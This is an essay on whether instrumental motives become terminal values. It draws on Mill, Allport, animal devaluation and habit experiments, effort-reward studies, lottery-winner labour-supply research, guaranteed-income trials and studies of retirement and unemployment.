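In *Utilitarianism* (1861), the English philosopher John Stuart Mill argued that people desire nothing but happiness. Virtue looked like a counterexample, because some people seem to want it for its own sake. Mill replied, in the chapter *Of What Sort of Proof the Principle of Utility Is Susceptible*, that virtue starts as a means to happiness and can become part of it. He compared it with money, which is at first no more desirable than "any heap of glittering pebbles" because its worth lies in what it buys. But money helps people get almost everything else they want, so they come to associate it with those things, and some end up wanting to have it more than they want to spend it.

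Critics objected that if happiness is pleasure, as Mill said, a coin can't be part of anyone's happiness. This is more of a problem for his theory of what is good than for his psychology, because a miser can want the coins themselves even if Mill was wrong about how that desire relates to happiness.

Mill's miser has in effect conflated means and ends himself, whereas Marklund and colleagues treated conflation as an AI system's mistake. A system would therefore describe the miser correctly only if it gave money a reward of its own.

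The best-known name for this change is "functional autonomy", from *The Functional Autonomy of Motives* by the American psychologist Gordon Allport (1937). He was arguing against Sigmund Freud and against William McDougall, who traced every adult motive to a few inborn instincts. McDougall's theory attributed a bric-a-brac collector's enthusiasm, for example, to the parental instinct. Allport thought adult motives grow out of earlier ones but no longer depend on them, much as a tree grows from a seed that no longer feeds it.

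One of Allport's examples is a sailor who came to love the sea while earning his living on it. He is now a wealthy banker and doesn't need the sea, yet he longs for it as much as ever. Another is a craftsman who can't bring himself to do a slipshod job, even when careful work earns him no praise and costs him money. Allport also describes a mother who at first looks after an unwanted child only because she fears the law and the neighbours. She comes to love the child and sticks by him when he grows up to be a criminal who drains her savings.

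McDougall objected that if practice could turn a means into a motive, then walking and getting dressed should be among our strongest motives, because we practise them every day. Allport answered that a skill motivates people only while they are still perfecting it. A child learning to walk will walk for the sake of it, but an adult walks to get somewhere. Art, science and love can motivate people for life because nobody ever finishes perfecting them. If he was right, the warehouse worker is less likely to become attached to lifting boxes, which she mastered in her first month, than to a part of the job she can always improve at.

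A common complaint about functional autonomy is that it names the change without explaining it. Allport's list of evidence supports the complaint. It includes rats that kept scratching their ears a month after an experimenter had irritated them, shellfish that kept burrowing in time with the tide after being moved to a laboratory, people with phobias, and a student who took a course because it met at a convenient hour and came to love the subject. These cases may have little in common except that the behaviour outlasted its first cause. The rats presumably did not love scratching, whereas the student may have found something in the subject that was worth wanting all along.

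Some of the examples may also involve a benefit that Allport overlooked. The craftsman may keep his standards, which no longer protect his income, because they help him think well of himself. If so, he might drop them if he found another way to do that.

### Three explanations of the change

Of the modern explanations, conditioned reinforcement is the closest to Mill's. If a light regularly comes on just before food arrives, the light can become rewarding, and an animal will then learn a new action just to switch it on. In the same way, a worker who hears the warehouse door before every payday might come to enjoy the sound. This acquired value should fade once the pairing ends. Allport noted that a dog stops salivating at a bell unless food sometimes follows, and he therefore doubted that conditioning could explain lifelong attachments. But money continues to buy things, so the miser's love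 of it keeps being reinforced. Similarly, if food became free, the warehouse would still be paired with other things the worker enjoys.

A habit links a situation to an action, so that a worker gets up when the alarm rings at five without thinking about the result. Rewards built the link, but the link contains no information about them, so the habit can't adjust when they lose their value. It should therefore persist at first in familiar surroundings and fail in unfamiliar ones, where nothing triggers it.

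The newest explanation concerns how people think of an activity and its goal. Kruglanski, Fishbach and colleagues (2018), in *A structural model of intrinsic motivation*, propose that people do something for its own sake when the activity and the goal have merged in their minds, which they call means-ends fusion. Fusion is a matter of degree, and four things increase it:

- The activity and the goal have occurred together many times.
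- The activity is the only way to the goal, or the goal is the only thing the activity leads to.
- The activity resembles the goal.
- The goal follows the activity quickly.

By these criteria, warehouse work should fuse poorly with food, which comes days later and is nothing like lifting boxes. It should fuse better with company, which the worker gets while she is lifting. Kruglanski and colleagues add that when an activity has fused with a goal, a person feels about the activity as she feels about the goal. *The Structure of Intrinsic Motivation* (Fishbach and Woolley, 2022) contrasts this theory with older ones, which hold that certain contents are motivating in themselves. On the fusion theory, almost any activity could become its own end if it were related to a goal in the right way.

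It is less clear what fusion implies when the reward stops. If work became fused with food partly because it was the only way to get food, free deliveries should weaken the link by providing another way. The feeling might still take months to wear off. The table applies each explanation to the worker, and the last column covers what happens if the warehouse moves to another town.

| Explanation | Just after food becomes free | Years later | If the warehouse moves |
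|---|---|---|---|
| Work is purely a means to food | She stops | She stays away | She doesn't follow it |
| Conditioned reinforcement | She still enjoys going in | The enjoyment fades unless other rewards keep it up | The new building appeals to her only as far as it resembles the old one |
| Habit | She goes in without much thought | The habit weakens if she breaks the routine | She probably stops, because the old cues have gone |
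| Fusion of work and food | She still feels about work as she felt about earning her dinner | The feeling weakens as she gets used to food from elsewhere | She may look for similar work while the feeling lasts |
| She now values work for itself | She carries on unless something matters more | She carries on unless her values change | She follows it or looks for similar work |

In the first few weeks, the middle three rows are hard to distinguish from the last one because all four predict that she will be at the gate.

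### Paying people for effort

Effort makes a good test case because almost everyone treats it as something to minimize. Rats that can get the same food from a light lever or a heavy one generally choose the light one. If reward can turn even effort into something that animals or people seek, it could probably do the same for many other means.

Eisenberger's *Learned Industriousness* (1992) proposed that when hard work regularly leads to a reward, the sensation of effort itself becomes a conditioned reinforcer, and so becomes less unpleasant. Because different tasks produce similar sensations, the change should carry over from one task to another.

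He drew on a 1967 experiment in which Wenrich and colleagues fed some rats after every run down an alley and others only after every fifteenth. They then taught all the rats to press a lever, giving them food for each press, and finally stopped the food. The rats that had been fed after every fifteenth run kept pressing longer, although they had never had to work hard at the lever. McCuller, Wong and Amsel got a similar result in 1976 with the tasks reversed.

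These rats may simply have learned that persistence brings food, in which case pressing was still a means of getting it. Eisenberger accepted that such learning contributes strongly to persistence after irregular rewards. In a later experiment, he and his colleagues therefore varied the force a rat had to use. Some presses on a stiff lever fail, so rats on that lever make more unrewarded presses. To remove this difference, the experimenters paired each of these rats with one on an easy lever, which had to make extra presses to match its partner's failures. The rats were also given a different task, running back and forth along an alley for food. When the food stopped, the rats from the stiff lever still ran considerably more.

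*Rewarding cognitive effort increases the intrinsic value of mental labor* (Clay, Mlynski and colleagues, 2022) adapted the idea for people. In the experiment, 121 people recruited at a German university watched a series of letters and pressed a key whenever a letter matched the letter shown one, two or three places earlier. After each of 15 rounds, they received between 1 and 60 cents. One group earned more when the round was harder and when they tried harder, which the experimenters judged from the timing of their heartbeats. The other group got random amounts. Neither group knew what determined the payments.

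Everyone then did 50 sums and chose how hard they should be, on a scale from 1 to 5. The experimenters told them that they would get no money and no feedback on how well they did. The experimenters had deliberately changed the task because paying people for an activity can make them less interested in it once the pay stops, which could have hidden any new liking for effort. The group that had earned money for effort chose an average difficulty of 3.10, and the other group chose 2.87.

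That difference is small, and it fell just short of statistical significance before Clay and colleagues adjusted for how good people thought they were at maths. They repeated the experiment online with five samples totalling 1,457 people, basing the payments on difficulty alone. The effect was significant in only two of the five samples, and the pooled difference was 0.22 standard deviations. At that size, a randomly chosen person from the effort group would pick harder sums than a randomly chosen person from the other group about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

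Lin and colleagues reported in 2024 that people they had rewarded for effort rather than performance also later chose harder levels of a task when there was nothing to earn. *The pleasure of effort* (Kraus, Mlynski and colleagues, 2025) describes those results as similar to Clay's but weaker.

Kraus and colleagues wanted to know whether people trained in this way enjoy effort or just choose it. They trained 194 people much as Clay had, but gave the comparison group the same sums of money as the effort group, in shuffled order. They then gave everyone easy and hard arithmetic problems without pay and measured the electrical activity of the muscle that produces a smile. After hard problems, this muscle was more active in the people who had earned money for effort. The groups did not differ before or during the problems. They also did not differ in how much they said they wanted to do the problems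 or liked doing them. Within the effort group, though, people whose smile muscles were more active after hard problems also tended to say they liked those problems more.

The timing of the smiles allows two readings. Kraus and colleagues suggest that people had come to enjoy having made an effort, because during training the money had always arrived just afterwards. But someone would also smile at that moment if some part of her still expected to be paid. *Training Willpower* (2022) describes Eisenberger's theory in almost these terms, with the feeling of effort raising the expectation of a large reward. If so, effort is still a sign of reward rather than an end in itself, even when the person knows that no reward is coming.

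Clay and colleagues could not rule out a short-lived bias towards hard tasks that resembles a habit. The preference lasted through all 50 sums, but these took only about 20 minutes and followed about 15 minutes of training. The experiments show that people can start to choose an effortful means without pay after very little training, but not that the choice would survive a year without pay. Clay and colleagues also point out that ordinary life may have the opposite effect, because people fail more often at difficult tasks, and those rewarded mostly for success could learn to dislike effort.

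### How to test whether an action still has a purpose

If an animal goes on working after the reward has lost its worth, it is no longer working for the reward. In 1981, Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson published a way to test this in rats, now known as outcome devaluation. It has three steps:

1. Train. Hungry rats learn to press a lever for one kind of food. They also get a second kind of food for nothing.
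2. Devalue. Away from the lever, the experimenters let the rats eat one of the foods and then inject a drug that makes them feel sick. After a few rounds, the rats refuse that food.
3. Test. The lever returns, but pressing it produces no food at all.

The test leaves out the food because a rat that pressed and got the nasty food would learn during the test to stop pressing. Without food, the rat has to rely on already knowing that pressing leads to this food and that this food is now bad. The experiment includes a second food because sickness might make a rat less active in general. Adams and Dickinson compared rats that had learned to refuse the food they worked for with rats that had learned to refuse the free food. Both groups had been ill, but the first group pressed less, so those rats had apparently been pressing to get that particular food.

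Adams found in 1982 that whether rats keep pressing a lever for food they no longer want depends on how much practice they have had. Rats that had earned 100 sugar pellets pressed the lever less after he made the pellets unpleasant. Rats that had earned 500 pressed it about as much as rats whose pellets were still good, even though they would not eat theirs.

One explanation is that each reward strengthens a direct link between the sight of the lever and the press. One version of this, from reinforcement learning, is that the rat stores a single number for how rewarding pressing has been. The number doesn't include what the rewards were, so it stays high when the pellets go bad, until the rat has pressed without reward often enough to lower it. A rat with less practice works out each time what pressing leads to and how good that is.

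Dickinson proposed another explanation in 1985. A beginner presses sometimes quickly and sometimes slowly, and so experiences that more pressing brings more food. An expert presses at a steady rate and hardly ever experiences what happens when the pressing stops. Similarly, a worker who has not missed a shift in ten years has no recent experience of what happens when they miss one.

Dickinson called such persistence "behavioural autonomy", which sounds like Allport's term but describes something different. An overtrained rat does not want the pellets, and nothing suggests that it wants to press the lever either. If it valued pressing for its own sake, we would expect it to find a new way to the lever when the old way was blocked, or to work for access to it. Habit alone would not lead it to do either. Similarly, a woman who loves her warehouse work will look for another warehouse when hers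 closes, while one who goes in from habit may drive to the old gate on her day off, notice where she is and turn round.

A devaluation test is more informative when the action stops, because an action that continues could reflect habit as easily as a terminal value. Allport counted rats that perform a learned task when they are full, or that keep taking a long path after learning a short one, as evidence that motives become independent. Habit can explain both behaviors without any new motive.

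Free food also differs slightly from devaluation. The worker likes her dinner as much as ever, but it no longer depends on her work. Psychologists can test this too, by feeding a rat whether or not it presses a lever. The same problem arises, because a habit that persists when the food loses its value may also persist when the food no longer depends on pressing.

### The search for habits in people

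People have habits, but psychologists have had trouble creating them by overtraining. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) reported five failed attempts. Researchers had shown many times that more practice makes healthy rats less sensitive to devaluation, but had little comparable evidence from people. An early study by Tricomi and colleagues found the effect, but three other groups failed to replicate it, according to *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* (2023).

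That paper reports a success with training moved from the laboratory to a phone game, which people could play in their daily lives. As with rats, people who had trained for longer were less likely to adjust when the outcome lost its value. But the most engaged players, who had practised more and won more rewards, were more likely to adjust. If the amount of practice alone created habits, these players should have been the most habitual. Perhaps they adjusted because they were still thinking about what they were doing.

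The experimenters also distinguished people who learned by relying on stored totals of past reward, as in the account of the overtrained rat above, from people who worked out the consequences of each action. Most researchers expect the first group to be more prone to habit, but in this exploratory analysis they were the ones who adjusted to the devaluation.

*Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits* (2025) describes a task that produces inflexible responses within about an hour. Its designers had to exclude about half of the participants in one experiment and about 30% in the next, and they have not yet tested whether the task predicts habits in daily life.

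The failures may have more to do with laboratories than with people. Someone who has just heard that a token is now worthless will usually pay attention and stop collecting it, and a few sessions of training can't compare with years of early shifts. *Demonstrating and disrupting well-learned habits* (2020) recounts a study in which Webb and colleagues trained people for five days to respond to a target. The participants could then break the habit with a simple plan of the form "if I see this, I will do that", but the same kind of plan did not break people's smoking habits. (Smoking involves a drug as well as a routine, so the comparison is imperfect.)

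It is therefore uncertain how strong the worker's habit is. Ten years of attendance haven't necessarily made her inflexible, since the most practised people in the phone game were often the most flexible. But even a thoughtful adult may take more than a week to adjust.

### Why a first reaction can mislead

An animal can also keep working for an outcome because it hasn't yet learned that the outcome has lost its appeal. Dickinson and Bernard Balleine called this kind of learning incentive learning. In experiments Balleine published in 1992, hungry rats learned to press a lever for a food they had never eaten before. He then fed them until they were no longer hungry and tested them at the lever without giving them any of the new food.

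Rats that had learned to press while hungry pressed about as much when they were full as rats that were still hungry. They pressed less only if Balleine had earlier let them eat the new food when they were full. Likewise, rats that had learned to press when full pressed more when they became hungry only if they had already eaten the food while hungry.

This differs from habit because these rats were working for the food, but with an outdated idea of how good it was. They had eaten it only when hungry, so they had no way to know that they would enjoy it less on a full stomach. Formally, the reward of eating depends on the animal's state, and the animal learns the reward for each state by eating in that state.

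A worker who has supported herself for ten years may not know whether she would still want to work if she didn't need the pay, because she has always needed it. She might keep her job because she expects free days to be empty, then spend one in the garden and find that she likes it. She might just as easily resign in the first week that she no longer needs the pay, having known free time only as a rest from work, and discover by spring that it no longer feels like a rest. Studies of people who leave work follow such adjustments over years.

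Habit and ignorance can both make a temporary reaction look like a terminal value. Suppose the worker's original log-odds of 2 consisted of −1 for the work itself, 1 for the food and 2 for habit. When the food becomes free, her log-odds fall to 1 and she works on 73% of mornings. An observer who takes this rate as her real preference will conclude that she likes the work. If the habit then loses half its strength each month, her attendance will fall to 50% after one month and 38% after two, and will eventually settle at about 27%, which reflects only her dislike of the work.

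A second measurement would have revealed this mistake, but by then her terminal values may have changed too. If her attendance falls steadily for six months, she could be losing a habit, discovering what she had always preferred, or acquiring a new preference. When a society keeps an old value for generations, parents and institutions are also teaching it to people who never knew the need it once met.

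Choices for which she has no routine are more informative in the early weeks. If the warehouse closes for repairs and she volunteers at another across town, habit is a poor explanation, because she has never made that journey before. She may still be wrong about what she would enjoy, so it also helps to let her try the new conditions first, as Balleine did with his rats. A two-week holiday would be a weak trial, because she knows her dinner will soon depend on the job again. She would learn only what it is like to rest from work she still needs.

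## What people do when money stops being a constraint

A large lottery prize, unlike a two-week holiday, can permanently remove the warehouse worker's need to earn. The Christian Science Monitor's *Powerball numbers* reports that about two thirds of Americans say they would keep working after such a win, but tax records show what thousands of actual winners did.

### What a prize changes and what it leaves alone

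We would learn little about the effect of money by comparing rich and poor people, because they differ in many other ways, and some people are rich because they love their work. A lottery is close to an experiment because winning depends on luck. But people who buy more tickets win more often, so researchers have to compare people who had the same chance of winning.

In *The Effect of Wealth on Individual and Household Labor Supply* (2017), Cesarini, Lindqvist and colleagues studied about 200,000 Swedish lottery players, sorting them into groups within which only luck determined the size of the prize. One group was the 1,509 people who won exactly one fixed prize in a December 1990 draw among holders of savings accounts that paid prizes instead of interest. In another lottery, winners drew a ticket from a stack on a morning television show to find out how much they would get.

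*How Americans Respond to Idiosyncratic and Exogenous Changes in Household Wealth and Unearned Income* (Golosov, Graber and colleagues, 2023) compares lottery winners with people who would win in a later year, because American tax records don't show how many tickets anyone bought. The two groups' earnings followed the same path until the first group won, so the prize is the most likely reason they diverged afterwards.

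A lottery prize changes the winner's income, but not what her job pays, what her neighbours think of people who don't work, or whether her colleagues need their wages. Golosov and colleagues wanted a change that affected one household at a time, because an economy-wide change would also have altered wages and prices.

The worker's free food cut the link between working and eating, but a prize leaves the link between working and pay intact, because a winner who goes to work still gets her wages. Those wages matter less to her because she already has plenty, just as food matters less to a rat that has been fed until it is full and then let back to the lever. The prize also pays for better ways to spend a free day, so a winner who leaves her job may have liked it well enough but liked sailing more.

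### How much less winners work

*Estimating the Effect of Unearned Income on Labor Earnings, Savings, and Consumption* (Imbens, Rubin and Sacerdote, 2001) uses a survey and earnings records to study people who played the Massachusetts lottery in the mid-1980s. Of the 496 people in the analysis, 237 had won a major prize, paid in yearly instalments over 20 years that averaged about $55,000 each. The other 259 had won only a small one-time prize. For each extra dollar of yearly prize money, people earned about 11 cents less. The effect was larger for winners aged 55 to 65, some of whom seem to have retired early.

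The study also included 43 people who received more than $100,000 a year, and $160,000 on average. 70% of them had earnings in the year before they won, and 33% did six years after the win. Some would have stopped anyway, since their average age was 50 when they won. Among people with small prizes, the share with earnings fell from 69% to 57% over the same period. The share fell about 25 percentage points more among the big winners, which is a large difference, but a third of them were still earning.

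In Sweden, Cesarini and colleagues found that lottery winners' yearly earnings fell by about 1.1% of the prize. Someone who won a million kronor, or about $140,000, earned about 11,000 kronor less each year, which was 5.5% of average earnings. The drop came almost at once and lasted more than ten years. There was little sign of the further decline we would expect if habit had kept many winners at work at first and then worn off.

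Golosov and colleagues found a larger effect among 90,731 Americans of working age who had won at least $30,000. Half of the prizes were below $68,000 before tax. In the first full year after the win, winners' wages were about 10% lower than they would otherwise have been. To compare prizes of different sizes, the researchers converted each into the yearly income it would provide if spread over the rest of the winner's life. Each extra dollar of this unearned income reduced the household's earnings by 52 cents.

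Much of the gap between 11 cents and 52 cents comes from measurement. Golosov and colleagues argue that earlier American studies understated the fall in earnings and overstated how much richer the winners had become. When they used those studies' measures, they got similar results. Measurement doesn't fully explain the difference between countries, because the Swedish and Dutch effects were still about 40% smaller than the American ones on matching measures. Swedes and Americans may value work differently, but they also face different taxes, and the Swedish pension system steers most people towards retiring at 65.

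The amount of pay people give up doesn't measure how attached they are to their work. In the American data, households in the top quarter of incomes gave up 67 cents of earnings per unearned dollar, and those in the bottom quarter gave up 31 cents. This doesn't show that richer people care less for their jobs, because a surgeon who takes one afternoon off gives up more pay than a cleaner who takes off two days. Employment fell more among poorer households. For each $100,000 of extra wealth, the share of lottery winners in work fell by 5.2 percentage points in the bottom quarter and 2.3 in the top quarter. People with high incomes may have jobs they would rather keep, or $100,000 may replace more years of a low wage.

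Most Swedish winners who cut back did so by working fewer hours. Winners worked an average of 1.3 fewer hours a week for each million kronor won, and shorter hours accounted for about four fifths of the drop in wages. Winners were no more likely than others to change their employer or occupation. *Labor Supply Effects of Winning a Lottery*, a study of the Dutch State Lottery by Picchio, Suetens and van Ours, found that Dutch winners also reduced their hours but seldom stopped working. The effect appeared mainly among young single people without children.

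Some American lottery winners seem to have used the money to change the kind of work they did. An extra $10,000 of unearned income a year did not make them switch employers more often overall, but it raised the chance of a move to a lower-paying employer by about 2 percentage points and lowered the chance of a move to a better-paying one by about the same amount. Winners were also more likely to start a business that made $15,000 a year or less, but no more likely to start a more profitable one. Golosov and colleagues interpret both results as people giving up pay for work they liked better. Tax records can't confirm this because they show what a job pays, not what it is like. If they are right, these winners valued some kinds of work for their own sake and had been taking less agreeable jobs for the money.

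### Who stays after a large win

Tax records also don't show why people keep working. Arvey, Harpaz and Liao, in *Work Centrality and Post-Award Work Behavior of Lottery Winners* (2004), asked winners in Ohio and Iowa what they had done about their jobs and how much they agreed with statements such as "Work should be considered central to life". The 117 people in the analysis had won $3.63 million on average, and 85.5% had kept working, mostly full time for the same employer. A 64-year-old bus driver who had won $20 million wrote that the lottery was "just a bonus that came my way".

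The people who kept working had won $2.59 million on average, which implies an average of nearly $10 million for the 17 who quit. Among winners of large prizes, those who thought work was central were much less likely to quit, but this attitude made no difference among winners of small prizes. We would expect this pattern if needing the money hides people's motives for working. Someone who wins $10 million can act on her feelings about work, while someone who wins $23,000 has to keep working either way, so her behaviour doesn't reveal how she feels.

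However, Arvey and colleagues asked about attitudes only after the win, in some cases many years later, so winners might have changed their view of how much work mattered to them to fit their decision to stay or leave. The researchers looked for signs that winning had changed attitudes and found that people with bigger prizes did not rate work as less central. This is weak reassurance, because a survey of 117 people could easily miss a moderate change.

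Many winners also didn't reply. Arvey and colleagues got answers from 16% of the people they reached. If people who had quit were only half as likely to answer as people who had stayed, the true share of quitters would be about 25%, not 14.5%. Imbens and colleagues had a response rate of 46% and found that people with larger prizes replied less often. Results also varied widely between H. Roy Kaplan's earlier surveys. In 1978 he reported that nearly 80% of million-dollar winners had quit, but in 1985 he found that only 11% of a broader group of winners had.

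Furaker and Hedenus (2009), in *Gambling Windfall Decisions*, asked Swedish winners about changes less drastic than quitting. Fewer than 12% had quit, but about 24% had taken unpaid full-time leave and 16% had shortened their hours, while 62% had done none of these. The size of the prize strongly affected who took leave or cut their hours. Unpaid leave lets people try free time before giving up their job. If the warehouse worker took six months off and came back, that would be better evidence that she likes the work than never having left.

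### Guaranteed income without a lottery ticket

Lottery players may differ from other people, and a prize is an unusual way to get money. Guaranteed-income trials avoid both problems by giving regular payments to randomly chosen people. The non-profit OpenResearch ran one such trial in Texas and Illinois, giving 1,000 people on low incomes $1,000 a month for three years with no conditions. A comparison group of 2,000 people received $50 a month. The larger payment raised the average recipient's household income by about 40%.

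*The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Eva Vivalt, Elizabeth Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) found that recipients' own income, excluding the payments, was about $1,500 a year lower than that of the people on $50, or about 13 cents lower for each extra dollar they received. Recipients worked about 1.3 hours less per week, and the share in the labour market was 2 percentage points lower. Their partners cut their hours by a similar amount.

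The trial also recorded what people did with the time, and leisure increased the most. Vivalt and colleagues asked detailed questions about job quality and found no improvement. They also found no clear increase in education or training, although some younger recipients may have studied more. The trial therefore provides little evidence that needing wages had kept most people from better jobs or courses.

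But the payments reduced these people's need to earn without removing it. Few households can live on $1,000 a month, and everyone knew the money would stop after three years. Anyone who quit would have had to find another job then, perhaps a worse one. A worker might sensibly use temporary payments to get some rest while keeping a job she would have quit if the payments had been permanent.

### Three explanations of a partial fall

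In almost all of these studies, people worked somewhat less, but most kept working. Several explanations fit this result. Suppose each worker at the warehouse used to go in on 88% of mornings (log-odds of 2), and a new weekly payment lowers the average to 73% (log-odds of 1).

Each worker might have mixed motives, with half of the original log-odds coming from the work and half from the food that the payment now covers. The average would also be 73% if a quarter of the workers disliked the work and went in only for food, as in explanation A, and the rest liked the work itself, as in explanation B. Or they might all dislike the work, and the payment might be too small to cover all their food. If food was worth 3 to them and the payment covers a third of it, the remaining 2 still outweighs the −1 for the work itself.

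| Explanation | Attendance of individual workers | If the payment increases |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed motives in each person | All at about 73% | Stays at 73% |
| A mix of people | A quarter at 27%, the rest at 88% | Average stays at 73% |
| A payment too small to remove the need | All at about 73% | Falls, reaching 27% when it covers all their food |

An observer would therefore need records for each person and payments of several sizes.

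Lottery winners differ in how they respond. Most of the Swedish winners in the survey kept working as before, while others left or took leave, though they had won different amounts. Many people cut their hours without stopping, which suggests mixed motives or a prize too small to live on. Cesarini and colleagues attribute roughly 40% of the fall in earnings in the first five years to people who stopped working, and the rest to people who stayed in work.

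The size of the prize matters too. Golosov and colleagues found that people who won between $30,000 and $300,000 cut their yearly earnings by more than $5.50 per $100 of extra wealth, while people who won over $1 million cut theirs by less than $1 per $100. People who stop working can't cut their earnings any further, however much they won, so the lower rate among big winners doesn't show that they care more about their work. In Massachusetts, the biggest prizes led to the biggest drop in the share of people with earnings. So part of the reason most people keep working after an ordinary win is that they still need the money.

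This can't explain the Massachusetts winners who kept earning while receiving an average of $160,000 a year from the lottery. They did not need wages for food or rent. They may have valued the work itself, other things that came with the job, or having more than the people around them, a need Keynes thought might never be satisfied. A pay cut would help distinguish these motives. If the worker wins millions and stays after the warehouse stops paying her, she isn't working for the wage.

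Habit or inexperience with free time could also keep her there at first, so it would help to follow each winner for several years. An average across winners can hide those who leave later if others come back.

### Whether the winners themselves change

Keynes feared that many people freed from economic need would not know what to do with themselves. The economist Erik Lindqvist and colleagues surveyed almost 5,000 Swedish lottery players between 5 and 22 years after the draw and published the results in 2020, as he describes in Stockholm University's *Winning the lottery*. Winners were more satisfied with their lives, largely because they were more satisfied with their finances. They also tended to be happier, but that difference was small enough to be due to chance. The study corrects a famous one from 1978 by Philip Brickman and colleagues, which found that winners were no happier than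 other people but included only 22 winners.

These results count against the idea that sudden wealth usually ruins people's lives. They are weaker evidence about the effects of no longer needing to work, because most Swedish winners kept their jobs and so didn't have to find other ways to spend their working hours.

A prize also tests how people value marriage, since it might allow some couples to divorce who had stayed together only because they couldn't afford to live apart. Golosov and colleagues found that each $100,000 of extra wealth lowered the share of married winners who divorced by about 0.7 percentage points, from about 11%, and made single winners slightly more likely to marry. Money worries may have been harming more marriages than they were holding together. The Swedish estimates pointed weakly towards more divorce, but were too imprecise to rule out a fall like the American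 one.

Studies of lottery winners' political attitudes come closer to measuring whether values change. Daniel Doherty, Alan Gerber and Donald Green reported in 2006 that Americans who won larger prizes were more hostile to inheritance taxes, and perhaps slightly more hostile to redistribution, but had much the same broad views about inequality. Nattavudh Powdthavee and Andrew Oswald found in 2014 that British winners tended to move to the political right, and that those who won more moved further.

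It is hard to say whether these people's terminal values had changed. A woman who has just become rich has a new reason to oppose a tax on her estate, even if she cares about the same people as before, so her opinion of the tax may be an instrumental value that changed with her wealth. A change in her view of what people deserve would be better evidence of a change in terminal values, and the American study found little sign of one. David Broockman and colleagues likewise found that three years of payments in the OpenResearch trial had little effect on recipients' political attitudes.

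Winners often say they haven't changed. The sociologist Anna Hedenus studied Swedish winners for her thesis, and in innovations-report's *Lottery winners do not want their winnings to change them*, she says many explain their steadiness by saying that "they are who they are". But winners know the stories about people who quit their jobs and wasted the money, and they may not want to sound like them. None of these studies measured the same people's values, such as how much they cared about achievement or helping others, before and after a win. So if a winner stops working after five years, the studies can't show whether she never valued work for its own sake or used to and no longer does.

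### Freeing one person and freeing everyone

Lottery winners choose whether to keep working while their colleagues and friends still have to work. If nobody needed to work, a job might offer less company and free time might offer more, so the winners' behaviour would overstate how many people would keep working.

Other effects could have the opposite result. A winner can enjoy her free time partly because people who need wages cook in the restaurants she visits and clean the ships she sails on. If they could all afford to stop working too, her money would buy less of their time unless machines did the work, and she might have more reason to go back to her job. The warehouse might also have to raise its pay or make the work more pleasant to keep anyone.

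Economists have tried to extend the results from lottery winners to whole countries. According to a research brief from the Becker Friedman Institute, Golosov and colleagues used a model of households to estimate the effects of a basic income of $12,000 a year. They calculated that average household earnings of about $50,000 would fall by more than $6,000, even before higher taxes discouraged work further. Funding the scheme would require an extra tax of about 27% on earnings, including about 2.5 percentage points to make up for the fall in earnings.

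A winner pays no such tax, so this calculation accounts for one important difference between freeing one person and freeing everyone. But it still relies on the behaviour of winners whose friends and colleagues had to work, and it assumes that taxes on earnings would fund a basic income. If AI did most of the work, the money would have to come from elsewhere, and there might be few jobs for people to choose to keep.

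Alaska comes closer to paying everyone, giving nearly all its residents a yearly dividend from a fund built on oil revenue. Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu compared Alaska with similar states and found that the dividend had not reduced the share of people in work but had increased part-time work by 1.8 percentage points. They suggest that some people worked less while others found jobs because Alaskans had more money to spend. But the dividend is usually between $1,000 and $2,000 a year, so Alaskans who needed a wage before it began still needed one afterwards.

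## What retirement and job loss show about the value of work

Retirement and job loss affect far more people than lottery wins do. Both groups stop working, but retired people live on a pension, while people who lose their jobs still need a wage. Comparing them can show what people miss when they stop working and whether anything else makes up for it.

### The same dinner for less money

Households spend much less on food after retirement. Using food diaries from American households, Aguiar and Hurst (2005), in *Consumption versus Expenditure*, found that retired people ate as much and as well as before but spent more time shopping and cooking. The fall in spending therefore need not mean that they saved too little or care less about eating. Unemployed households, by contrast, cut both their spending and what they ate.

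The retired people spent less money on food but more time getting it, so someone who saw only their receipts would have wrongly concluded that they were eating less. Likewise, if the warehouse worker stops going in, that would not show that she has stopped caring about what she got there, because she may have found it elsewhere.

That reasoning holds even if the example is wrong, as it may be. Stephens and Toohey (2018), in *Changes in Nutrient Intake at Retirement*, traced the result to a flawed survey from 1989–91, in which only 58% of people completed the first day's food record. Excluding that survey and a similar one, they estimated that men's calorie intake falls by about 19% at retirement. Flamang finds that paying lower prices for identical products explains at most 8.5% of the fall in spending, and that people mostly buy less food and worse food. Some may want less, while others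 can't afford more. In a review of this research, Hurst attributes much of the variation between households to people who had to retire because of ill health.

### What a job supplies besides pay

During the Great Depression, the only large employer in the Austrian village of Marienthal closed its textile factory. Marie Jahoda and her colleagues studied the villagers and called their sudden free time a "tragic gift" because the days became chaotic and people squandered them. One woman said that returning to the factory would be the happiest day of her life, and added, "It's not only for the money".

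Jahoda later separated the manifest function of a job, which is to earn a living, from five latent functions, which a job supplies without anyone intending it:

- Time structure: work divides up the day and the week.
- Social contact: workers regularly meet people outside their families.
- Collective purpose: workers feel useful to others and part of something larger.
- Status: other people respect someone who has a job.
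- Activity: other people's goals get the worker moving.

Jahoda thought that people need all five to stay mentally healthy, and that hobbies and voluntary work rarely supply enough of them. If she was right, the warehouse worker would suffer without her job even with free food at her door. Fryer argued instead that lack of money causes most of the harm, because poor people cannot plan their lives.

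*Employment status, psychological needs, and mental health* (Paul, Scholl and colleagues, 2023) combined 106 studies to test Jahoda's theory. The table shows, in standard deviations, how much more of each function employed people reported than the other two groups did.

| Latent function | Employed compared with unemployed | Employed compared with retired |
|---|---|---|
| Status | 0.94 | 0.16 |
| Time structure | 0.59 | No clear difference |
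| Activity | 0.51 | 0.97 |
| Collective purpose | 0.45 | 0.56 |
| Social contact | 0.39 | 1.05 |

A randomly chosen employed person reports more status than a randomly chosen unemployed person about 75% of the time when the gap is 0.94, and about 55% of the time when it is 0.16.

Retired people therefore go without much of what Jahoda thought everyone needs, yet most are content. *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* (Chan, Bales and colleagues, 2026), a review by researchers at Google DeepMind, reports that over 90% of American retirees are satisfied with their lives. In one study it describes, about 70% of people felt much the same after retiring as before, about 25% felt worse for a while and then recovered, and about 5% steadily improved.

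Retired people might do better than unemployed people because they have more money and lose almost no status. They are also older, which may account for part of the gap in contact and activity. Paul and colleagues found that a person's finances predicted mental health slightly better than any latent function did. Collective purpose, time structure and status came next, while contact and activity added very little. Finances and the five latent functions together explained 19% of the variation in mental health. These are correlations, and depression can also make people feel useless or lose track of their days.

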